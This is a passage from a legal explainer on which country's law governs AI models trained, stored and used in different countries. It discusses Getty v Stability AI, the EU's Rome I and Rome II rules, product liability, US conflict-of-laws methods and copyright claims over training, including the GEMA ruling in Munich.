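# Which country's rules govern an AI model trained in one country and used in another

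## Where a model is made, kept and used, and the questions the law asks about each place

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer works through a very large collection of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time. Deployment means making the finished model available for use. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it and send it to others. A company can therefore train a model in one country, store it in a second and sell access to it in a third, and each of the three countries may claim that its law applies.

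In January 2023 Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, an English company, in London. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Although the defendant and the court were both English, Getty dropped this main claim before the trial ended. The judge recounts in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) that Getty dropped it after accepting that it had no evidence of any training in the United Kingdom.

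Getty kept a narrower argument, that Stability had imported an infringing article into the UK by offering the weights there. It lost on that too, and took the point to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty did better on its trade mark claim, which concerned images bearing its watermark that users in the UK could generate. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the judge found infringement there. So English law could reach the model's use in the UK but, on the evidence Getty had, not its training.

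### The acts in a model's life

Stable Diffusion's history contains at least eight acts to which some country's law might attach.

LAION, a non-profit registered in Hamburg, collected data by filtering a public archive of the web. In March 2022 it announced a dataset of 5.85 billion entries, each pairing the web address of a picture with a caption. The pictures stayed on the servers their owners used. LAION's registration in Hamburg does not settle where it did the work, because around the time of the announcement Stability gave it access to a cluster of Amazon's computers outside the UK.

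A developer training on a list of image addresses must first download the images. According to Stability, the training process downloaded each image to storage on the Amazon cluster and then made temporary copies in the memory of the graphics processors. Each photograph was therefore copied twice, in a place that depended on whose machines the developer was using. Copyright claims over training mostly concern this copying, and much less the computation that follows.

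Training happens in the building that houses the processors, but the people who run it may be elsewhere. The researchers behind the first Stable Diffusion belonged to a university group in Munich and reached the cluster over the internet. Developers also sometimes choose a location for access to chips. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* recounts that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. Each engineer carried 15 hard drives, and the drives held 80 terabytes of training data. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot, they came home with several hundred gigabytes, including the weights, which is roughly a hundredth of what they took out, or less. Malaysia's government was still verifying the reports when Fortune (2025) covered them. OODA Loop's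 *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* names Alibaba and ByteDance among the companies training models in South-East Asian data centres.

After training, a model's weights are kept in storage, and the location of the data centre can be a misleading guide to which country's rules apply, because the operator is often from another country. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. The estimate is rough, since it rests on public reports and more than a third of the total value had no identifiable operator. Still, it shows that storing weights in Europe or Asia may not put them beyond the US government's reach.

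Fine-tuning adjusts a model's existing weights by training it further on a smaller set of new data. It happens wherever the person doing it has a computer, and that person need not know how the original developer built the model. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) consider a model whose original training broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. They ask how EU regulators should treat someone who later adapts that model for a local purpose but had no part in the breach.

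Sending or publishing the weights involves an uploader, a server and a downloader, possibly in three countries. Stable Diffusion's first public versions were published on the website Hugging Face in August 2022, and by October Stability had reported more than 200,000 downloads in a press release. Paul, Weiss reads the judgment as placing this act in the downloader's country, at least under the UK's import rule, because offering the weights for download, followed by actual downloads in the UK, amounted to importation.

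Inference means running a user's request through the model's weights to produce an answer, and it takes place on whichever machine holds the working copy. Legislators have paid it less attention than training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the computing-power thresholds that the EU, the US and the UK have adopted or proposed for advanced models, and finds that all of them count the computation used in training and none attaches a duty to inference.

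The last step is using the model's output, for example by publishing a picture it made or rejecting a job applicant it scored poorly. This happens where the user is, or where the user's decision takes effect, and the developer may not know where that is. Some legislators have nonetheless made their laws apply based on where the output is used. Article 2(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) analyses, covers suppliers and professional users of AI systems who are outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

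None of these places is the obvious one to determine which country's rules apply. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* when they consider which country's law an AI system should be designed to follow. The options they list include the locations of the servers, the developer, the deployer, the user and the people affected, and they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

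### Three ways for a model to reach another country

A foreign user can access a model remotely, through a copy hosted nearby, or by downloading the weights. These routes differ in what crosses the border and in how much control the developer keeps.

| Way of deployment | Where the weights are | What crosses the border | Who can switch the model off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | On the provider's servers abroad | Every query and every answer | The provider |
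| Hosted copy | In a data centre in or near the user's country | The weights, once per version; queries can stay local | The provider or the data centre's operator |
| Downloadable weights | On the user's own machine | The weights, once per download | Only the person who holds the copy |

Remote access is usually through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Stability offered both. Its DreamStudio website ran on computers outside the UK, so a British user who typed a request there sent text abroad and got a picture back. Stability never published the weights of version 1.6 of the model, which was available only by remote access.

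Providers use a hosted copy for customers who do not want their queries to leave the country or region. They place the weights in a local data centre and run the model there. The user may notice no difference from remote access, but the copy is now in the customer's country, where a court order or an inspector can reach it.

Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, so its developer gives up control of the file. Users could download the early versions of Stable Diffusion and run them offline on a consumer graphics card, without sending anything to Stability. During the lawsuit, Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures, and Getty accepted that this gave it most of what it could have won on that point. Such a block works on a service the company runs but has no effect on a copy on somebody's laptop. Fine-tuning reduces the developer's control further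 because, in Ansari's assessment, it removes the safeguards built into the model and leaves at most those on the surrounding platform.

In all three cases the training data stays behind, except possibly for any parts the model has memorised, meaning retained in a way that lets someone extract them. If the weights hold personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable living person), sending the file abroad may amount to sending the data abroad, which the GDPR permits only under conditions. Regulators would then have existing cross-border rules that apply to the file wherever it goes. If the weights do not hold personal data, regulators need some other basis for following a model overseas, including when they want to enforce a safety duty.

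### Four questions that people run together

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three powers of a state: to make rules for some conduct, to try cases about it, and to enforce the outcome. A state may have one of these powers over a model without having the others. Which country's law the court applies is a separate question.

The power to make rules has the loosest limits. In an article for American lawyers, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) argues that countries have accepted no meaningful geographical limit on it. Courts and scholars hold that a state should regulate foreign conduct only when that conduct has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home, but the firm thinks this test excludes almost nothing in practice. Richardson and colleagues, following a standard American restatement of foreign relations law, describe a firmer limit, under which a state needs a recognised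 link, such as conduct or substantial effects on its territory, or the nationality of the person or company. For AI the disagreement matters little, because a model open to the public online has effects nearly everywhere. California's AI transparency law, SB 942, is typical. It covers systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, and *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that the company's location is irrelevant.

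A court needs a closer tie to a foreign company to try it than a state needs to regulate it. Baker McKenzie gives the example of California's consumer privacy statute, which binds a foreign company as soon as its website collects Californians' internet addresses. A California court can hear a case against that company only if the company has targeted consumers in the state, and a passive website is not enough. A foreign developer could therefore break a California law without any California court having the power to try it.

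A court with authority to hear a dispute must still decide which law to apply. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats as foundational the distinction between the court's authority, which belongs to the law of procedure, and the law governing the dispute, which belongs to private international law, the body of rules for private disputes with foreign elements. The rules for picking the governing law are called choice of law.

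Enforcement is the most strictly territorial of the four. No state may send police or bailiffs into another without consent, so a winning party depends on assets within reach or on foreign courts willing to help. California's courts, for instance, will recognise a foreign award of money but not a foreign injunction. This matters for people worried about a model's safety, because they usually want a court to order that the model be withdrawn or changed. Richardson and colleagues argue that several governments may claim authority over one data centre, and that which of them prevails depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states.

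### Private claims and public regulation

The High Court did apply foreign law in the Getty case, on a side issue. Getty's right to sue over many of the photographs depended on whether photographers had granted it exclusive licences, and New York law governed what those licences meant. The English judge therefore heard evidence about New York law and used it to interpret the contracts.

A court hearing a private claim may apply another country's law. The claim concerns what two parties owe each other, and they may have arranged their affairs under that law long before the dispute. If every court applied its own law, a claimant could change the outcome by suing in a different country. Parties to a contract can usually settle the matter in advance with a clause naming the governing law, but Baker McKenzie warns that such a clause does not displace mandatory rules such as consumer protection,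 privacy, competition and criminal law.

A regulator asks only whether its own country's statute reaches the company in question, because its powers come from that statute and it cannot fine anyone under another country's law. It may need to study foreign law as a fact, for instance to judge how well another country protects data, but it does not choose between laws. Sometimes the legislature has answered the question explicitly, as the EU did for output used in the Union. Sometimes courts settle it only after years of litigation. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal in London took up the case of Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company in dispute with the UK's data protection regulator. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, identifies the GDPR's territorial reach as an issue in the appeal.

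In a private dispute, the court normally applies one governing law to each issue. Under public law, however, regulators in Brussels, London and Sacramento can all apply their own statutes to the same model at once, and complying with one statute is no defence to breaching another.

Data protection involves both public and private law. An unlawful transfer of personal data can lead to a fine from a regulator and a damages claim from the person whose data it was, and the applicable law is determined differently for each. *Party Autonomy in Determining the Law Applicable to Non-contractual Obligations* (2026), which compares EU and Japanese law, observes that research on cross-border data has concentrated on public law. It instead examines whether an agreement between the parties can influence which law governs such a damages claim.

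### The order of the questions

A lawyer, regulator or developer with a cross-border model to deal with can proceed as follows:

1. Place each act on the map, from collecting the data to using the answers, and note who performed it.
2. If a private party is suing, find the law that governs each claim. Copyright claims over training need separate treatment.
3. Decide whether the weights contain personal data.
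4. If they do, decide whether moving or opening them across a border is a data transfer.
5. Check which safety statutes and export controls reach the model by their own terms.
6. Work out who can enforce the result, alone or with another country's help.

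## Choosing the applicable law when one private party sues another

Suppose a woman in Leipzig asks a chatbot how to take a blood-thinning medicine. The chatbot gives a dose several times too high, she follows it, and she spends two weeks in hospital. A company with its head office in Austin trained the model at a data centre in Texas and sells access through a website open to German customers. If she sues, the court must decide which country's law determines whether the company owes her anything. Courts in the EU, England and the United States use different methods to choose, and the choice also depends on whether she relies on her contract with the company or on a tort, meaning a wrong that the law remedies whether or not the parties have a contract.

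### Injury and loss in EU courts

Courts in every EU country except Denmark choose the law for torts under *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), which lawyers call Rome II. The regulation can select the law of a non-EU country, so a German court may have to apply the law of Texas.

Under Article 4 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, the general rule is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies. For a physical injury, that is the country where the person was injured. The place where the defendant acted does not count, and neither do places where only indirect consequences occur. In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied this rule to a fatal road accident in Italy and held that Italian law governed even the claim of the victim's father, who lived in Romania.

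Article 4 has two exceptions. First, if both parties have their habitual residence in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A company's habitual residence is its place of central administration, or the location of a branch if the harm arose from that branch's operation. The Austin company and the Leipzig user therefore share a habitual residence only if the harm arose from the operation of a German branch. Second, an escape clause applies another country's law if the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with that country, for instance through a contract between the parties.

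Financial loss is harder to locate than physical injury. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered an online example in *Wunner* in January 2026. According to the Court's *Online games of chance* (2026), an Austrian lost money on the website of a gambling company licensed in Malta but not in Austria. He sued its two directors, who argued for Maltese law because it did not make them liable. The Court held that the loss occurred where the player lived, so Austrian law applied as a general rule. The directors' conduct in Malta was only the event that gave rise to the damage and did not affect the choice of law, as the law firm GA_P explains in *Application of Austrian law to liability in tort of directors*.

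The Court left the Austrian judges free to apply the escape clause. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had thought the clause unavailable. According to Mondaq's *The digital dice roll*, he would reserve it for clear-cut cases, and he did not think a Maltese business and a Maltese bank account made this one clear-cut. The ruling would help a German who lost savings on a chatbot's investment tips. It may not settle the matter, though, because the Court relied partly on Austria's ban on unlicensed gambling, which protected the player at home. The German's case would be a closer parallel if the developer needed a German licence to give investment advice.

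For damage caused by a product, Article 5 replaces the general rule. The court first checks whether the two sides live in the same country. If they do not, it applies the first of these laws that fits:

1. The law of the country where the injured person lived, if the product was on the market there.
2. The law of the country where that person acquired the product, if it was on the market there.
3. The law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there.

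If the defendant shows that it could not reasonably have foreseen the marketing of the product, or one of the same type, in that country, the law of the defendant's own country applies instead. Article 5 also has an escape clause like the one in Article 4.

In the Leipzig case, German law applies at the first step because the company sells to Germans. The general rule also leads to German law, so nobody needs to decide whether a chatbot is a product for this purpose. German law then governs who is liable, the defences, the burden of proof, the amount of damages and the time limit for suing.

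### What obeying the rules in Texas is worth

The company may answer that it followed every safety rule in force in Texas. Article 17 requires a court assessing the defendant's conduct to take account of the safety rules in force at the place and time of the event that gave rise to liability, but only "as a matter of fact and in so far as is appropriate". The legislators gave road safety as an example, so a court that applies one country's law to a crash in another should still consider the speed limit where the crash happened.

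German law would still decide the case, but the Texan rules would be evidence about whether the company behaved reasonably. How much that evidence helps the company depends on the claim. If the user alleges negligence, the company's conduct is the central issue, so compliance with a specific Texan testing rule could help it considerably. Under strict liability, the claimant need not show fault, so the court has little conduct to assess. If Texas has no rule on the point, the company cannot rely on compliance, and if it broke a Texan rule, the breach counts against it under Article 17.

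The user can also dispute where the event took place. The company will argue that it happened in Texas, where the model was trained. She could say that the wrong was offering a medical chatbot to the German public without adequate testing, in which case the rules in force in Germany matter more. Courts have had few chances to settle this. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2025) notes that most member states had seen few choice-of-law problems involving AI and concludes that it may be too early for AI-specific rules.

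Under Article 16 of the EU's Rome II Regulation, a court may apply its own country's overriding mandatory rules whatever law governs the claim. This narrow category covers only rules that a country regards as crucial to protecting its public interests. An ordinary rule on compensation does not qualify merely because the parties cannot contract out of it. Some duties in the EU's AI Act may qualify, if the Act applies to the developer.

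### The new Product Liability Directive

If a court chooses German law, it must apply that country's product liability rules, which are about to change. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A model on sale before then stays under the 1985 rules. If a developer replaces its model every few months, each replacement will probably count as a new product placed on the market, though a court may have to confirm that.

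The directive contains no choice-of-law rules. A claimant benefits from it only if Rome II leads to the law of an EU country and that country has written the directive into its own law, because a directive does not bind private companies directly. Germany has done so. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, the Bundestag passed its act on 8 October 2026, while Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December. For a while, it may therefore matter whether the user lives in Germany or Austria.

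It is less clear whether the directive covers harm caused by bad advice. Under its preamble, AI systems are products even when customers reach them through the cloud, and their developers count as manufacturers, but information is not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held under the old directive that a wrong health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the tip, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when the author had meant minutes. The Austin company would cite that case. The user would argue that a chatbot's answer is the result of running software, and that the preamble names execution as a way software causes damage. Her argument seems stronger because a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composes its advice for the person asking, but no court has yet applied the new text.

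If the directive applies, the user must prove the defect, her injury and the causal link. A court presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence the court has required. It also presumes one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. A breach of EU safety rules can therefore help her win damages over a model trained in Texas. The company's compliance with Texan law would be a defence only if a legal requirement had caused the defect, not if Texan law merely permitted the design.

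The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone does not trigger it, so people with those claims must use other law, often national rules on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims but formally withdrew it, as EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports. By October 2026, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

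### If the company never offered the model in Germany

Suppose the website blocks German visitors, and the woman gets in by using a virtual private network to appear to be in the United States. Nobody has marketed the product in Germany, so the first and third steps of Article 5 do not apply. The second depends on where she acquired access, which is hard to determine for an online service. If she acquired it in the United States, the court must choose a particular state's law, because Rome II treats each territory with its own tort law as a separate country.

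If none of the steps fits, Rome II does not specify which law applies. Scholars have suggested falling back on Article 4, which leads to German law, or applying the law of the defendant's country, following the reasoning behind the foreseeability defence. The defendant's law seems fairer to a company that tried to stay out of Germany. If Texan law then led to very large punitive damages, the German court could refuse to award them on grounds of public policy.

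Whether a chatbot is a product made no difference earlier, but it could now decide the case. If it is not a product for the purposes of Rome II, Article 4 applies from the start and provides no foreseeability defence. German law would govern unless the company could use the escape clause. Even under German law, the company would have a defence under the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. The user would then have to prove negligence by a company that had taken steps to keep her out.

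The result is different if the Austin company publishes the model's weights and a Berlin firm downloads them, fine-tunes the model and sells a health chatbot to Germans. The product is then on the German market, and the Austin company could hardly call that unforeseeable after publishing its model to the world. Licence restrictions may not help it argue otherwise. Meta's terms for its Llama 3.2 models withheld rights to the multimodal versions from people and companies based in the EU, but exempted end users of products built on them, which suggests that Meta expected such products to reach Europeans.

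The Commission has noted a related uncertainty over whether "product" in the three steps means the item that caused the harm or any product of the same type. On the wider reading, a developer that sells an older model in Germany but withholds the newer one counts as having marketed the newer one there too. The foreseeability defence would not help the developer, because it expressly fails where the company could have foreseen the marketing of a similar product.

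Liability under the directive would fall first on the Berlin firm, either for selling the chatbot under its own name or for substantially modifying the model. The Austin company might be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it would be exempt if its model were free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Many open-weight models may not qualify, because their licences restrict what users may do and the directive's preamble describes free software as software that anyone may run, change and pass on.

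### Privacy and defamation

Rome II does not cover violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named person in Leipzig, a German court uses Germany's own choice-of-law statute. Under that statute, the court applies the law of the place where the defendant acted, unless the claimant chooses the law of the place where the harm took effect. A court in another member state may use a different test. According to the Commission's report, governments could not agree on a common rule because they balance privacy and free expression differently, but most would now prefer one.

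If model weights were classified as personal data, a person whose data a model had memorised could claim compensation under the GDPR, which gives the same right in every member state. The GDPR has no rules for calculating the sum, however, so national law determines it, and which country's law applies depends on choice-of-law rules that the EU has not harmonised.

### Contracts, and the clause choosing Californian law

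Most AI companies' terms of service name a governing law, and for an American company it is often California's. EU courts judge such clauses under Rome I, a 2008 regulation on contracts, which generally lets the parties choose any country's law, even one with no link to the deal. If they choose none, the law of the service provider's country normally governs a contract for services.

Consumers get more protection. If a company directs its business to the consumer's country, that country's law applies by default. The contract may choose another law, but the consumer keeps the protection of any home-country rules that consumers cannot sign away. The user in Leipzig would therefore keep her German consumer rights under a contract governed by Californian law. In a 2016 case about Amazon's terms, which chose the law of Luxembourg, the Court of Justice also held that such a clause is unfair if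 it leads consumers to believe that only the chosen law applies.

The clause also does not bring her injury claim under California law. Under Rome II, a consumer can agree to a governing law for a tort only after the event that caused the damage. Businesses can agree beforehand if they negotiate the agreement freely. A hospital that bargains over its access terms could choose the law in advance, but one that merely clicks "accept" on standard terms has a good argument that it did not freely negotiate them.

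Rome I has its own exception for the overriding mandatory rules of the court's country. A court may also give effect to such rules from the country where the parties must perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful.

None of this limits a regulator, which acts under its own statute and is not a party to the contract. Rome I does not cover administrative matters. A German data protection authority can investigate the Austin company under the GDPR even if every customer has accepted Californian law.

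### English courts

The United Kingdom kept both regulations when it left the EU. The UK version of *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007) retains the general rule on the place of damage. An English court would therefore handle the case of a user in Leeds much as a German court handles the one in Leipzig. It need not follow *Wunner*, because Court of Justice rulings made after 2020 do not bind English judges, though judges may take them into account.

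For defamation, England has kept an older test, under which the claimant must normally have a good claim both in English law and in the law of the place where the wrong occurred. The larger difference is in the liability rules themselves. The new directive does not apply in Great Britain, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity. A user injured in England might therefore have to prove negligence when a user injured in Germany would not.

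### American courts

The woman might instead sue in Texas, where the company has its assets and records. Each American state has its own method for choosing the applicable law, and some still apply the law of the place of injury as a fixed rule.

Under interest analysis, which Brainerd Currie developed in the 1950s and 1960s, a judge looks at the purpose of each competing rule. A well-known example of this kind of reasoning is *Babcock v. Jackson*, which New York's highest court decided in 1963. A New York passenger was hurt in Ontario in a car driven by her New York host. Ontario barred passengers from suing their hosts, largely to protect insurers from collusive claims. The court saw no Ontario interest in whether one New Yorker could sue another over a crash in a New York car, so it applied New York law. Lawyers call a case like this a false conflict.

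The Leipzig case could be a true conflict. Germany has an interest in compensating its residents. Texas requires a claimant who alleges a defective design to prove that a safer alternative existed, and it has an interest in protecting its manufacturers through that requirement. Currie thought the court should apply its own law in such cases. California's courts instead ask which state's policy would be undermined more if the court didn't apply that state's law.

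Texas follows the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a guide that the American Law Institute published in 1971 and that about half the states use for torts. Under it, the judge applies the law of the place with the most significant relationship to the issue, weighing where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship centres. For personal injury, the judge starts with the law of the place of injury, which favours German law. But the judge decides issue by issue and might apply German law to her compensation and Texan law to punitive damages, which are meant to deter conduct in Texas. If the company had never offered the model in Germany, the place of injury would be more a matter of chance, and the case for Texan law would be stronger on every issue. The Texan court might also decline the case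 because a German court is better suited to hear it.

Under the US Supreme Court's presumption against extraterritoriality, a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly provided otherwise. If the statute does not reach abroad, the court identifies its focus and asks whether the events relevant to that focus took place in the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), foreign investors alleged that part of a fraud had happened in Florida, but they lost because the statute focused on the purchase of shares and they had bought theirs in Australia. Training a model in Texas may likewise not be enough if a statute's focus is the sale to the user or the injury. In *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), the Court required a domestic injury for private claims under the federal racketeering statute, even though some of its criminal prohibitions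 reach foreign conduct. The presumption does not apply to the judge-made law of negligence, so it would not bar the user's main claim.

### Exposure to every country's law

The main objection to place-of-damage rules is that a developer with users in a hundred countries faces a hundred tort laws for a single training run. It cannot build one model that satisfies them all, and it may not know where its users are. The European Commission accepts part of this objection in a report describing a "mosaic" of laws for online torts that cause damage in many countries. The report also notes that in a collective action the court must locate each victim's damage separately, which raises costs for claimants too.

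The argument for applying the law of the place where the damage occurs is that a developer should answer for the markets it could foresee. It chooses where to sell and can adjust its prices, buy insurance or withdraw, while the user cannot know where the model was trained. The European Union's legislators thought this rule was fair to both sides, and for products they added a foreseeability defence. A rule based on the place of training would also let developers choose their liability law by renting servers in a particular country, much as some Chinese companies have moved training to Malaysia for access to chips.

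The reply works well for remote access and hosted copies, where the provider can refuse customers from a country. It works less well for open weights, because publication makes almost every market foreseeable and the developer cannot withdraw from any of them afterwards. It also doesn't help a small company with a worldwide service, which foresees all its markets and has to deal with all their laws. The new directive eases that burden within the EU, since member states may not make its rules stricter or looser.

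Article 4, which covers claims over financial loss, also lacks a foreseeability defence. In 2012 the European Parliament proposed one for privacy and defamation claims. Courts would have applied the law of the country where the most significant part of the damage occurred, or the law of the defendant's country if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen substantial consequences where the damage occurred. The EU has not adopted the proposal, and in its 2025 report the Commission promised only further analysis.

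## Copyright claims over training done abroad

Rome II has a separate rule for copyright. The woman in Leipzig could rely on German law because she fell ill in Germany. A songwriter in Leipzig whose songs were used to train the same model also loses licence fees in Germany, but the place of her loss does not decide which law applies. Under Article 8, the court applies the law of the country for which she claims protection, meaning the country whose copyright she relies on. This need not be the country where she sues.

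Under the Berne Convention, an 1886 treaty that nearly every country has joined, a song written in Germany is automatically protected in every other member country by that country's own law. The songwriter therefore owns separate copyrights in the same song, including a German, an American and an Indian one, and each normally covers only what people do in that country.

Poesen explains in *Which Country's Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI* that a court applies the law of the country whose copyright the claimant relies on, and that this law protects her only against infringing acts that took place in that country. If a developer copied a songwriter's work in Texas, the court would apply German law to her claim under German copyright, but the claim would fail because the copying took place outside Germany. A claim under American copyright would meet the location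 requirement, but whether the developer needed her permission would then depend on American law.

Article 8 also leaves less room for adjustment than the rules on injury. It has no escape clause and makes no exception when both parties live in the same country. The parties cannot agree on a different law, even after a dispute has begun.

Training involves several acts of copying, and the court has to locate each one. If a developer downloads recordings to a server in Frankfurt and sends them to Texas for training, German law governs the download, regardless of the law that applies in Texas. The claimant needs evidence of where the copying took place, but usually only the developer knows which machines it used. Getty's training claim in London failed for lack of this evidence.

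### Copying in one country and selling in another

Countries differ on whether a developer needs permission to train on protected works. In the EU, an exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out. Opt-outs for online material must be machine-readable. The UK's equivalent covers only non-commercial research. Singapore allows commercial analysis and does not let owners exclude it by contract. US courts decide case by case under the fair use doctrine, and in 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use on the evidence before them.

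A developer can therefore copy works in a country where copying is lawful and sell the finished model in one where that copying would have been unlawful. Poesen calls this forum shopping, although the developer is choosing where to copy rather than which court will hear a case. For example, copyright law does not require a company that trains in the United States to follow the European opt-out, because American law has no such mechanism.

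It is hard to show how often developers choose a location for this reason. American companies train in America largely because their chips and staff are there, and the Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia wanted chips. The developer's motive doesn't change the songwriter's position. She can sue in the United States, where foreign works need no registration before a lawsuit, but she has to win on fair use, and the large fixed sums that American law allows per work go only to owners who registered in time.

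Copyright has always varied by country, so differences in the rules on AI training are arguably not a problem in themselves. George Orwell's books came out of copyright in Canada two decades before they did in Britain, so in 2010 a Canadian publisher could lawfully print *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without paying anyone. Britain could accept this because its law could stop the Canadian copies from being sold there. The same protection applies to an AI model only if the model is a copy of a protected work, and courts in London and Munich have reached different results on that point.

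If it is not a copy, closing the gap means changing the factor that links the claim to a country. The proposals Poesen reviews each have a weakness:

- The law of the country where the server holding the original work stands. The legal scholar Alexander Peukert calls this *lex scraping*. Owners could then pick a favourable law by choosing where to host their works, and large websites keep copies in many countries anyway.
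- The law of the developer's home country. A developer could move to a lenient country, though moving a company is harder than renting servers.
- The law of the countries where the infringement has its effects. This would catch a model trained abroad on European works and then sold in Europe. It would also subject a single training run to the law of every country where the model is on sale.
- A weighing of several factors, such as the developer's home, the place of copying and the place of damage. A group of European scholars proposed this in a set of model rules called the CLIP Principles. Its drafters had in mind infringements that happen everywhere at once over the internet, whereas the copying for a training run happens in a few identifiable places.

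Another drawback of the weighing approach is that a developer has to decide what to copy before training starts, when it cannot know which law a court will later apply.

### Getty's argument that the model is an imported copy

After Getty dropped its training claim, it relied on a rule in English law for goods made abroad. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person infringes copyright by importing an "infringing copy", or dealing in one commercially, if they know or have reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, even if it was lawful to make it there.

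Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an article, that Stability had imported them into the UK by offering them for download there, and that making them in the UK would have infringed copyright because training involves copying the photographs. This argument did not require Getty to show that the weights still contained any photograph, and Getty did not try to.

The High Court agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object, so weights stored on a server or sent over the internet can count as articles under the Act. But Getty lost because the judge held that an infringing copy must, at some point, have been a copy of the work. She compared the weights with a games console's memory chip, which an earlier case had treated as an infringing copy while it briefly held part of a game during play. On the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy,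 because training adjusted them without storing the photographs.

Getty's reading has some support in the wording, because the statutory test depends on how someone *made* the article. It also fits the rule's purpose of stopping people from avoiding British copyright by moving production overseas. But it leads to odd results. Suppose a furniture maker abroad photocopies a design manual without permission and uses it to build a chair. On Getty's reading, the chair could be an infringing copy of the manual, because making it the same way in Britain would have involved an infringement. The judge's reading avoids this, but it leaves most models largely outside the rule.

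The Court of Appeal heard Getty's appeal in the week of 9 November 2026. If Getty wins, weights that people download in the UK, or that a company hosts there, would count as imported articles, but a model that stays on servers abroad, like Stability's version 1.6, would not. The ruling would therefore have the greatest effect on developers who publish their weights.

Because Stability is an English company, Getty could also in principle have asked an English court to hear a claim over training in the United States and apply American law to it. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court allowed Lucasfilm to sue an English prop maker in England for infringing American copyright in Stormtrooper helmets. Getty took its American claims to American courts instead. The Lucasfilm case shows that a court may be able to try a claim over foreign copying even when its own copyright law does not reach it, and a German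 court has now done this with AI training.

### Lyrics inside a German copy of the weights

GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers and songwriters, has won two cases in Munich. One was against OpenAI, over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced largely word for word in answer to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found for GEMA on the main points.

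OpenAI argued that its models do not store texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. The court thought the form of storage did not matter. European copyright law covers copies made by any means and in any form, and a work can be fixed in a medium even if people need a machine to perceive it. The court reasoned that the weights must contain the lyrics, because the model could reproduce them from a simple prompt and they were too long and distinctive for this to be a coincidence.

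The court found that the text and data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because it permits the copies needed to analyse a work but not keeping the whole work in the finished model. OpenAI has appealed.

Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026) take the opposing view in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google. They argue that training as such does not copy works into the model, because it records statistical patterns and does not fix protected expression. They accept that more evidence about the technical steps would be valuable.

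Whether a model's weights contain a copy of a work is a factual question about that work and that model, so neither position holds for every case. Stable Diffusion's weights take up a few gigabytes, and its developers trained it on billions of images. That leaves a byte or two per image on average, which is too little to store most of them in recognisable form. But the lyrics of a famous song may appear on thousands of web pages, and a model trained on all those copies may memorise the lyrics, as experiments that extract training text have found.

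The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different findings about the model weights. The English judge held that weights that never contained a copy of a work are not themselves a copy, while the German judges found that the weights in their case contained particular song lyrics. An English court could follow the London ruling and still treat a model that had memorised a song as an infringing copy, if the claimant proved the memorisation.

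If the weights contain the song, as the German finding holds, anyone who stores the file makes or keeps a copy of the song wherever the storage is. A developer that trained a model in Texas and keeps a copy of it in Frankfurt has therefore copied the song in Germany. German copyright law applies to that act under Article 8 without any extension abroad, wherever the training took place.

### A German court and American training

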